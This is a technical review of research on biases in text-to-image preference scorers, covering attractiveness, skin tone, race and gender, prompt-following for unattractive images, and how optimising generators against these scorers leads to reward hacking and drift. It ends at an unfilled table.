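In one example from the paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises and odd teeth. The researchers blurred it and had GPT-Image-2, a generator from 2026, restore it as an unattractive face. The restored face had no obvious artifacts, but ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's image higher. PickScore's gap of 0.49 implies that people would choose that image about 62% of the time, and HPSv2.1's scores, 0.30 and 0.26 before multiplying by 100, imply well over 90%. But this is a single pair that the researchers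 picked to illustrate their point.

### Other captions and real photographs

A neutral caption gives the scorer little information beyond the face's appearance, so Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a template that mentions the edited attribute, and captions that a language model wrote for each image. The model-written captions usually lowered the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward the correlation disappeared. The other scorers kept a positive correlation with every type of caption.

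The lower correlations don't necessarily mean a smaller bias. Each prompt shifts scores by a different unknown constant, so giving each image its own caption adds variation unrelated to the edit. This variation would lower the correlation even if attractive faces got the same bonus.

To rule out editing traces, the researchers used unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because its training data included photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of face photographs, and the yes-or-no "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. If about half the CelebA-HQ faces have the label and scores are normally distributed, a random face with the label outscores a random face without it about 70% of the time.

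A LASSO regression on all the CelebA labels gave a similar result. LASSO drops predictors one by one as a penalty increases. Attractiveness remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. The last attribute to drop out is always the one with the highest correlation, so the fact that attractiveness lasted longest adds little beyond that correlation. But the large gap suggests that the other labels explain little that attractiveness doesn't.

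Attractive celebrities may have better photographs, taken by professionals in flattering light, which weakens the test on unedited photographs. The edits avoid this problem by keeping the photograph the same, but they may leave traces. Since the two tests have different weaknesses and both give a positive correlation, a learned preference for attractive faces is the most plausible explanation, at least for HPSv3. It also fits the user study, in which people favoured such faces.

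### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues then tried to correct finished scores without retraining the scorers. A separate network predicts each face's attractiveness $A$, and the corrected score is $\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$. They choose the two coefficients to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original. The second contains the mutual information $I$, which measures how much one could learn about the corrected score from the attractiveness and is zero if the two are independent. The weight $\lambda$ is eight times the variance of the original scores.

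They generated 10,000 face images with each of five generators, fitted the correction on 1,000 and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

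The loss explains why some correlation remains. For normally distributed quantities with a small correlation $\rho$, mutual information is about $\rho^2/2$. Measure everything in standard deviations, and suppose the correction subtracts $b$ times the attractiveness from a score whose correlation with it is $r$. If the first term is an average over images, the loss is roughly

$$b^2 + 4(r-b)^2,$$

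which is lowest at $b = 0.8r$. The correction should therefore remove about four fifths of the correlation, leaving 0.07 of the original 0.33, close to the measured 0.09. A larger $\lambda$ would remove more.

This correction wouldn't fix a leaderboard that ranks generators by average score, though. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so the best $\beta_1$ is the one that leaves the average score unchanged. Because the researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each generator, a generator that makes all its faces more attractive keeps its entire advantage in average score. The correction reorders images from the same generator, which could help with best-of-n, but comparing generators would require one fit to all their images together.

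The subtraction could also remove something useful. A generated face with misshapen eyes probably gets a low predicted attractiveness, so the correction raises its score relative to the others. The lower correlations show that the subtraction works as intended, but Mannering and colleagues don't test whether the corrected scores agree better with people's judgements of image quality.

### Lighter and darker skin

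In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026; not the Xu behind ImageReward) changed skin lightness without using a generative network. The edit makes skin pixels lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 units on a 100-unit scale and leaves the rest of the image alone, giving seven levels including the original. Xu applied it to 210 photographs from FairFace, a collection labelled by race and gender, and to 54 faces generated with SDXL. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 received the neutral prompt "a photo", while LAION-Aesthetics takes no prompt.

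Xu summarises the results in two numbers. The "fidelity index" is positive if the score falls when the skin gets either lighter or darker. The "asymmetry" is positive if lighter versions score higher than darker ones, and negative if they score lower. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

| Scorer | Fidelity index, generated faces | Fidelity index, real faces | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces |
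|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.005 | 0.074* | −0.211* | 0.032* |
| PickScore | 0.256* | 0.088* | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| ImageReward | −0.019 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| HPSv2 | 0.0013* | −0.0008* | −0.0027* | 0.0022* |

On the generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics appears to score darker skin much higher. When Xu used it to pick the best of four versions, the chosen faces had skin 26 degrees darker on a dermatological scale, about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On real faces, the asymmetry was much smaller and had the opposite sign, and the selected skin tone shifted by 0.2 degrees, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Anyone who audited the scorer with only generated faces would have reported a large bias in the wrong direction.

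On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore instead show an inverted U: the unedited photograph scores highest, and scores fall as it is edited in either direction. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. The name is a little misleading, because a scorer receives one image at a time and cannot compare it with the original. Something in the edited photographs must lower their scores, perhaps skin that no longer fits the light in the scene. In that case, the inverted U largely reflects editing traces.

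Xu's control experiments fit this explanation. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered scores about as much as changing the skin did, so the penalty isn't specific to skin. The drop was 0.81 times the skin penalty for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio is distinguishable from 1. The penalty doesn't apply to every edit either. Blurring the image lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores about six times as much as changing the skin did, but strong blurring raised PickScore scores. Blurring also lowered ImageReward scores, and a shift in hue raised them slightly.

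ImageReward has no clear inverted U on real faces, and HPSv2's fidelity index has the opposite sign. Xu considers HPSv2 practically insensitive to the edits because its numbers are so small, but that may only reflect the units. HPSv2 scores often appear as raw cosines between 0.2 and 0.3, as in the face example above, and the paper's numbers look like cosines too. Multiplied by 100, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, HPSv2's asymmetry on real faces becomes 0.22 points in favour of lighter skin, which is larger than PickScore's fidelity index of 0.088.

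The best-of-four results support this reading, because they depend only on the order of the scores, not their units. HPSv2's choices were 14.3 degrees darker than random ones on generated faces and 4.3 degrees lighter on real faces. PickScore's were darker on both, by 5.2 and 3.2 degrees respectively. HPSv2 is also the only one of the four scorers whose response to skin tone differed reliably between racial groups. On average, its scores rose with lighter skin for White and Middle Eastern faces and with darker skin for Black faces. There were only 30 photographs per group, so this is worth checking on a larger set.

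Xu attributes the very different results for the generated faces to differences in how SDXL renders light and dark skin. Those differences would be a serious problem when comparing different images, but here each image is compared with an edited version of itself, so they should mostly cancel. Perhaps SDXL lights faces in a way that makes darkening them an improvement. The 54 faces also came from only three scenes and three random seeds, which limits their variety.

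Effects are significant in opposite directions on generated and real faces in only four of Xu's 12 combinations of scorer and measure (fidelity index, asymmetry and best-of-four shift). Three of those four involve HPSv2, while PickScore's effects mostly just shrink. Results on generated faces therefore need checking on photographs before anyone relies on their size or direction.

A similar experiment on body width shows that traces of editing can badly interfere with the results. Xu stretched or squeezed the torso in generated images, and the scores of LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward fell about equally in both directions. Among edits of the same image, scores had a correlation of −0.40 with the amount of distortion and almost none with measured body width. The lack of correlation with width is weak evidence, because the width measurement barely responded to the known amount of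 stretching. But the similar drop in both directions suggests that warping lowered the scores, and Xu rightly doesn't claim to have measured a bias about body type.

### Matched images of different people

A different approach is to compare images that show different people in otherwise similar scenes. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used three collections of such images, CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. They scored the images with several sets of prompts and fitted a regression for each scorer, collection and prompt:

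$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}).$$

If race and gender didn't matter, the last three coefficients would be around zero. The researchers also ranked the images in each matched set and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". If the scorers had linked White faces with good qualities, the order should have changed for negative prompts. It did change for VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its text and isn't a preference scorer. VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. HPSv2 and ImageReward seem to give White faces higher scores regardless of the prompt. Average ranks don't measure how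 much higher, because a tiny but consistent advantage gives the same ranks as a huge one.

Gender mattered most in prompts about occupations, which on average made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. Scores tended to favour men in jobs that are mostly male in US employment statistics and women in jobs that are mostly female. The exceptions were all majority-female jobs in which men scored higher. The pattern also appeared in CLIP and VQAScore, which were not trained on people's choices between images, so much of it may come from pretraining on captioned pictures. Gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job.

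This is compatible with Xu's finding that scorers have only a weak preference about skin tone on real faces, because the experiments change different things. Making someone's skin 15 units lighter doesn't change their hair or face shape, so a scorer could ignore the lightness edit and still favour one racial group. In another part of their study, Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone as a stand-in for race but rejected it, partly because lighting affected the estimates so much. Xu also says that the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

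The skin edit isolates a single property, so it reveals little about race. The matched images show what people would recognise as different groups, but they can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, as Magid and colleagues acknowledge. They are also generated, and a generator may render some groups better than others. Xu's results on generated faces carried over poorly to photographs, so the racial rankings need checking on photographs too. Agreement across three collections makes it unlikely that a quirk of one collection explains the rankings, but a weakness shared by image generators still could.

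Neither study asked people to judge the same images, so the studies can show that a score depends on race or skin tone, but not whether this comes from the scorer's raters, its backbone or differences in image quality. The attractiveness bias is the only one in this section with a matching experiment on people.

### When the prompt asks for an unattractive image

Users sometimes want an unattractive image. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training generators towards one general idea of beauty narrows artistic expression. They used a VLM to rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for things such as poor lighting, clashing colours, blur or negative emotions. For each caption, they generated one image from the original and one from the rewritten prompt. They then used each scorer to pick the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a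 large VLM, which agreed well with human raters.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L, without preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. For a prompt that asked for poor lighting and noise, it gave 11.56 to a clean image that ignored the request and 0.17 to the one that followed it. It seems to have learned to give flawed images low scores. Its training data would teach it this, because a rater comparing two images for an ordinary prompt has every reason to reject the noisy one. HPSv3 is unlikely to have failed because it couldn't read the prompt well enough, since it has by far the most capable language backbone in the table and much simpler models managed the task. Guo and colleagues say the scorers are doing what their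 developers intended, and that the aim is the problem.

The test makes CLIP and BLIP look better than they may be, however. The paper's accuracy and F1 figures (F1 is another measure of classification performance) imply that the unconventional image was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more. A scorer that always chose the uglier image would do very well. It would be more informative to see how much the rewritten prompt changes the scorer's preference. With $p_o$ as the original prompt, $p_a$ as the rewritten one, and $I_o$ and $I_a$ as the images made from them, that change is

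$$\big[s(p_a,I_a)-s(p_a,I_o)\big]-\big[s(p_o,I_a)-s(p_o,I_o)\big].$$

Suppose a scorer rates the clean image 5 points higher under the original prompt and 2 points higher under the rewritten one. The rewritten prompt narrowed the gap by 3 points, so the request affected the scores, but too weakly for the right image to score higher. If the gap stays at 5, the request had no effect. Both cases count as the same mistake in the table, though the second is much worse.

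Guo and colleagues also ran a more tightly controlled test with faces. They generated images of happy people, edited them so the people looked angry, fearful or sad, and used prompts that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the correct image 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. HPSv2 was correct 70%, 64% and 88% of the time, and BLIP 96%, 79% and 95%, so the emotions were clearly visible in the images.

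The original image always showed a happy face and the correct answer was always the edited image, so any penalty for editing traces would look like a bias against negative emotions. Starting with angry faces and editing them to look happy would separate the two effects. HPSv3's accuracy varies a lot between emotions, which suggests that editing traces don't explain all of its errors, but some emotions may also be harder to edit in without leaving traces.

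The results on real photographs have a similar problem. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They generated a clean version of each one and scored both images with a prompt that asked for the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average, which under the Bradley–Terry model means people would almost always choose it. But the images in each pair differ in source as well as style, since one is a photograph and the other is generated. Repeating the comparison with ordinary photographs would show how much of the gap is due to style.

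They also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, a score that would rank tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators. This ranking is weak evidence because the paintings and the generators had different prompts, and scores for different prompts don't share a zero point. The photograph test avoids this problem by using the same prompt for both images in each pair.

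### Plain images and rich ones

Scorers may prefer an image that shows the prompt and little else, even for ordinary prompts. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to add details of style, texture and background to 800 short prompts. They then ran the short and expanded versions through six image generators. For every generator, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all gave lower average scores to the images from the expanded prompts.

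The drops are consistent but often tiny. PickScore's average fell from 22.034 to 22.012 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which implies the richer image would win about 49.5% of the time. Its largest drop, 0.29 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, implies a win rate of about 43%. ImageReward's drops range from 0.015 to 0.27. Optimisation can still turn these small penalties into a noticeable effect if it keeps pushing in the same direction.

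Ba and colleagues explain the drops through the way CLIP compares images with text. They treat the cosine as roughly

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}},$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information the image and the text share, $I(t)$ is the information in the text, and $I(v|t)$ is what the image adds. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of it. With 5 units of extra detail, the formula gives $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.67$. With 12 units, it gives 0.50. The second image shows everything in the prompt but scores lower because it also shows more.

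This analogy captures a real risk in using similarity to measure quality, but it isn't a derivation. A cosine between two learned vectors doesn't have to behave like a ratio of information, and preference training can change which details matter. ImageReward's scores also fell, even though it doesn't compute a cosine. However, ImageReward starts from BLIP, which was trained to match images with text, so the more general idea that matching penalises extra detail could still be right.

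But in the same paper, Ba and colleagues found that scorers usually favoured the richer images Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from expanded prompts over the images Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. PickScore scored the Stable Diffusion 3.5 image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and ImageReward in 58%. The newer generator probably accounts for much of this. So a scorer may slightly penalise added detail when the generator stays the same, but still favour a richer image that is also better made.

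The richer image also may not deserve a higher score. Ba and colleagues define it as the better one in their dataset without asking people to choose between it and the plain version. Many people would probably prefer it, but someone who types "a cat" might just want a cat, without the gradient background and cinematic lighting. Human votes on pairs from the same generator would show whether the lower scores are mistakes.

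### What people weigh and what models overlook

Knowing how much weight people give the prompt helps show whether a scorer gives it too little. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. The participants judged each pair on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style, the presence of the requested objects, and overall quality. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and especially strongly with aesthetics.

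This could mean that people don't care much whether the requested objects are there, or that both images usually contained them and so differed little in that respect. The other correlations may be too high, because the same person gave all seven ratings for a pair, and someone who likes an image overall may also rate its anatomy generously.

General VLM judges weighed the attributes differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended heavily on whether the objects were present. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were only weakly correlated with one another, which could mean that it judges each attribute more independently than people do, or that its ratings are noisier. Yet its overall ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50 and above the 0.40 of HPSv2 and ImageReward. Two judges can therefore match people's overall ratings about equally well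 while basing their own on quite different things.

An edit can also reveal a fault when the score stays the same. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered images of a 3D human body, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones, and asked a human evaluator and VLMs whether the anatomy was correct. The human was right 78.2% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, about the same as guessing. A smaller VLM that the researchers trained on the task reached only 57.6%, although similar training brought it to 91.2% at judging whether objects were in the right positions.

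The VLM judges often called valid but energetic poses impossible, such as a person kicking a football. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. Their estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. These judges date from 2024, and newer VLMs may do better. The preference scorers couldn't take the test because they don't answer questions, but the result is a warning for scorers with a VLM backbone. If thousands of examples made to teach a network about joints barely helped, preference labels may not be enough.

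## Experiments that push the score up

Best-of-n and RL fine-tuning select for images that a scorer overrates, so a scorer that ranks existing images fairly well can still be a poor optimization target.

### From accuracy to selection

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores and the true quality of a generator's images follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. True quality here means how good people would judge the image to be on the whole. The scorer ranks two random images correctly if the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in quality. The chance of that is

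$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 77%, which HPSv3 reaches on its own test set, corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.75, and 65% corresponds to about 0.45. In best-of-16, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score. The winner's true quality is on average $\rho$ times as many standard deviations above the mean quality, so the 77% scorer gains about 1.3 standard deviations in quality and the 65% scorer about 0.8. An image 1.3 standard deviations above average is better than about 91% of the generator's images, and one 0.8 above is better than 79%, so on these assumptions even a mediocre scorer is well worth using.

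The accuracy figures are rough, though. Errors in the human labels lower them, and including pairs from different generators, which are easier to judge, makes them too high for best-of-n. The earlier estimate of 56% for HPSv3 on same-generator pairs would mean a correlation of 0.19 and a gain of only 0.3, although that test left out the easy pairs.

In this model, choosing from more images always helps, though slowly, so the model can't explain why images would get worse as the score rises. Rare, large errors can. Suppose one image in a thousand has a true quality 3 standard deviations below average but contains something the scorer overrates so badly that the image outscores every ordinary one. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an image, so accuracy falls only from 77% to 76.8%. The effect on selection is far larger. The table gives the average quality of the highest-scoring image,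 in standard deviations.

| Images to choose from | Chance that at least one is overrated | Quality if there were no overrated images | Quality with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.43 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.89 | −3.00 |

This scorer seems to work when tested on 16 or 100 images, but with 1,000 it does worse than picking at random.

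Few people generate 1,000 images for one prompt, but training runs generate far more than that in total. In the runs by Ban and colleagues, each step generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images, and a run lasts up to 150 steps. If the scorer overrates one image in a thousand, the first step will produce about one such image. Training then makes similar images more likely, so later batches contain more of them. Because all prompts share the same weights, whatever raises the score for one prompt can spread to others. Methods that follow the scorer's gradient can move towards overrated images without first generating one by chance.

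*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that optimising an image generator for a higher score can do harm. The harm was greatest when the scorer agreed poorly with human judgement. The paper's correction, TextNorm, compares an image's score under its own prompt with its scores under similar prompts that ask for something different, so an image that scores well under all of them gains little.

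### Training on a single score

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a generator with versions of about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for roughly 3,000 steps on different rewards. The rewards were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM that another team had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector.

Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt matching. Training on the detector or the matching reward had roughly the opposite effect. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise steadily under any reward. In the HPSv2 run, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

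Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes with the requested object in the middle. Artifacts appeared under all three, including a human body merged with a bear's head. This fits the artifact test, in which HPSv2 did about as well as guessing and the detector mostly gave both images the same score.

Falling scores on other metrics are only indirect evidence of worse images, because those metrics have faults too. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the results on the WISE prompts for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. For the 1-billion-parameter version, HPSv2 training raised all three ratings. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. Training on a flawed scorer may still improve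 a weak generator by correcting faults the scorer can detect. A stronger generator has fewer such faults, so more of any further rise in the score has to come from the scorer's errors.

Human ratings are available for a different generator, FLUX.1-dev. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on HPSv2.1 with three existing methods: the gradient methods ReFL (from the ImageReward paper) and DRaFT-LV, and the RL method DanceGRPO. The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.289 to between 0.296 and 0.298. Multiplying the scores by 100 and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted win rate of 67% to 71% against the original generator.

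The raters didn't see that improvement. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators judged the images for each of 500 prompts. They rated 5.3% of the original generator's images "excellent" overall, compared with 3.1% for ReFL, 3.7% for DanceGRPO and 4.7% for DRaFT-LV. These drops are small and count only the top grade of four, so they are weak evidence that the images got worse, but much better evidence that the images didn't improve as much as the score implied.

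PickScore and ImageReward also rose in all three runs, although neither was part of the training. A developer using them as an independent check would have concluded that the training had worked.

### The same problem with a much newer scorer

Ban and colleagues tested whether a large scorer trained on recent votes avoids the problem by fine-tuning FLUX.2-dev once with PickScore and once with Arena's own 27-billion-parameter scorer. Every 30 steps, they had a VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the fine-tuned generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts, in both orders. Quality, as judged by the VLM rather than by human voters, levelled off and then fell in both runs.

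At its best checkpoint, the generator trained on the Arena scorer won 50.7% of the comparisons, so it was no better than the original. The one trained on PickScore won 46.1% and was below 50% from the first checkpoint onwards. These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts that produced the figures.

Prompt following suffered most. Both generators fell below 50% on this measure and kept getting worse, while the one trained on the Arena scorer stayed competitive on aesthetics. Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single score, which lets better looks make up for missing content.

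The comparison between the two scorers is less clear because the judges disagreed. GPT-5.4 put the generator trained on the Arena scorer at 41.7% and the one trained on PickScore at 51.7%, while Gemini ranked the Arena-trained generator higher. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, so the judges must weigh something differently. Their verdicts don't show which scorer is easier to exploit, but neither judge found a clear improvement from training on either score alone.

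The results were worse for Ideogram 4, a stronger generator. Even with an added reward for rendering text correctly, its win rate as judged by Gemini was 26.6% after training on the Arena scorer and 33.4% after training on PickScore. As with Janus-Pro, training hurt the better generator more. That could be a coincidence, since FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 differ in many other ways.

### Brightness and colour

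How images drift depends on the scorer. Shen and colleagues associate HPSv2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple and ImageReward with overexposure. *Follow-Your-Preference++* measures some of this drift in image inpainting, where a model fills in missing parts of a picture.

For each incomplete picture, the researchers generated 16 versions and used a scorer to pick the best and worst. They trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better image more likely and the worse one less likely relative to the original model. GPT-4 rated the results for brightness, complexity of composition, and colour. Training the inpainting model BrushNet on HPSv2's choices gave ratings of 79.2, 83.0 and 81.3, and training it on PickScore's choices gave 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6. For another model, FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings from the two scorers' choices differed by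 about 1 point or less.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* concludes that PickScore and HPSv2 favour opposite kinds of image, with PickScore favouring dim, simple and muted ones. The example images support this, but the ratings don't include BrushNet before training, so they would look the same if training with PickScore had no effect on colour and only training with HPSv2 changed it.

The preference for vivid images also appears in HPSv2's training data, HPDv2. In 1,000 pairs from that dataset, GPT-4 rated the images people chose higher than the ones they rejected, by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, all three differences were below 0.3. This explains HPSv2's drift towards vivid images well, but training on the choices of people who are indifferent to vividness wouldn't make a scorer penalise it.

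Whether the drift helps or harms depends on how vivid the generator's images already are. BrushNet's are vivid, and training it on HPSv2's choices barely improved its overall GPT-4 rating (79.4 to 79.9), while training it on PickScore's raised the rating to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill's images are plainer, and its rating rose slightly more with HPSv2's choices (83.9 to 84.7) than with PickScore's (83.9 to 84.2).

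The researchers also increased the amount of training data they built with HPSv2. Ratings from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor kept improving, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. *Follow-Your-Preference++* suggests that the scorers share some biases, which would also explain why PickScore and ImageReward did not detect the problem in Shen and colleagues' runs.

### Faces, age and race

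Some drift changes who is in the picture. Two studies examined this with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which it makes an image. Each step follows the gradient of the score:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\, \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\Big[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda\, s\big(p,\, G(\varepsilon_t,p)\big)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt, $s$ the score and $\eta$ the step size. $K$ is a regularisation term, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score.

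*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* applies ReNO with HPSv2.1 to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and uses a separate network to rate attractiveness from 0 to 1. The generator PixArt-α followed the prompt before optimisation, with an average rating of 0.15, but the average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps. Over the same steps, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, which implies that people would choose the optimised image over 99% of the time. HPSv2.1 received the same text, so it gave much higher scores to images that contradicted the prompt. SDXL-Turbo did not follow the prompt very well initially, and its average rating rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

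The attractiveness network is itself a proxy. Its output matches human labels on only 81% of real celebrity photographs, and it may respond to good lighting or smooth skin. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is hard to attribute to such errors, and the change is obvious in the example images. In a longer test, ratings also rose for prompts that asked for an attractive face or just a face.

Optimisation also changed the age and gender of faces. Among 300 PixArt-α images, a classifier labelled 61 faces male before and female after, and only 3 the other way round. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Mannering and colleagues found similar changes when they fine-tuned a small face generator on PickScore, and that generator often turned non-white faces white. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and its faces tended to become more attractive over three passes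 through the training data.

Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether perceived race and gender change when the prompt mentions neither. They started with images of people from particular groups and used neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". After optimisation for HPSv2 or ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people as White. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women to men, the opposite of the shift HPSv2.1 produced in the face experiment. Optimising for CLIP, which has had no preference training, changed more than 26% of the women to men, so some of this drift probably comes from pretraining.

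The shift towards White faces fits the rankings from the matched-image experiments. ReNO keeps following the gradient, so even a small scoring advantage can change most of the images. However, the classifier may exaggerate the effect. If optimisation makes an image brighter, as it might with HPSv2, the classifier could label the same person differently. Human labels for a sample of the images would help to separate real changes in the faces from classifier errors.

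With PickScore, optimisation instead increased how often a classifier flagged sexual content, by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. The prompts were ordinary descriptions, such as a woman holding a phone. PickScore was trained on clicks by visitors to a public website, which may explain the increase, but the experiment didn't trace the cause.

### Combining several scorers

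If different scorers make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the error. Under the normal model above, the average of nine scorers, each with 65% accuracy and independent errors, would exceed 80%. If half of each scorer's error variance were common to all of them, the average would reach only about 69%, and adding more scorers would hardly help. An optimiser can still exploit the errors they share.

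*Follow-Your-Preference++* ranks the 16 candidate images by each of nine scorers and averages the ranks, so the scorers' different scales don't matter. According to GPT-4, the combination did slightly worse than the best single scorer on both generators (82.2 against 82.7 for PickScore on BrushNet, and 84.6 against 84.7 for HPSv2 on FLUX.1 Fill), but it doesn't require knowing in advance which scorer suits the generator.

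The combination remained open to reward hacking, and the researchers tried to improve it. Training on how many other candidates each image beats, instead of only on the best and worst, raised GPT-4's rating from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill, after they tuned the training settings. Dropping VQAScore, the weakest scorer, gave ratings of 83.7 and 89.0. The BrushNet gains are smaller than the standard deviation of its GPT-4 rating, about 0.9. The user study doesn't show how much combining scorers helps, because it compares these models with other inpainting models and not with versions trained on one scorer.

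RL puts more pressure on a combination of rewards. Hong and colleagues found that using HPSv2 together with the object detector gave steadier results than either alone, but the over-saturation and artifacts remained. Ban and colleagues tried an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's similarity score, with extra rewards for object placement and text in two of its five stages. With Gemini as the judge, the resulting generator won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, fewer than after training on PickScore alone. The recipe differs in other ways too, so the combination may not have caused the drop, but it didn't prevent training from making the generator worse.

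### Limiting the drift

Another remedy is to penalise the generator for moving too far from where it started. RL methods often subtract $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. The best possible generator under that rule makes each image with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original generator. A large $\beta$ keeps the new generator close to the old one.

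The earlier example shows how sensitive the result can be to $\beta$. If the one-in-a-thousand overrated images score 6 standard deviations above average, then with $\beta = 2$ they make up 1.7% of the output, and average quality rises by about 0.3 standard deviations. With $\beta = 1$, they make up 20%, which cancels the whole gain in quality. With $\beta = 0.5$, they make up 96%. The average score keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so it can't be used to decide where to stop.

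In experiments with language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that such a penalty worked much like stopping the training early and didn't improve quality for a given distance from the original model. For image scorers, the evidence is mostly incidental. Ban and colleagues list a small penalty, weighted 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev and 0.001 for Ideogram 4, and training on preference scores alone still failed. A stronger penalty might have prevented the damage, but it would also have left less room to improve.

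### Rewards that look for specific faults

Hong and colleagues' artifact detector, ArtifactReward, directly addresses one known weakness. Its score is the probability a VLM gives to an image having no artifacts, not counting deliberate artistic styles or deliberately surreal elements. The researchers added this score to each of their rewards and trained again. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

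| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
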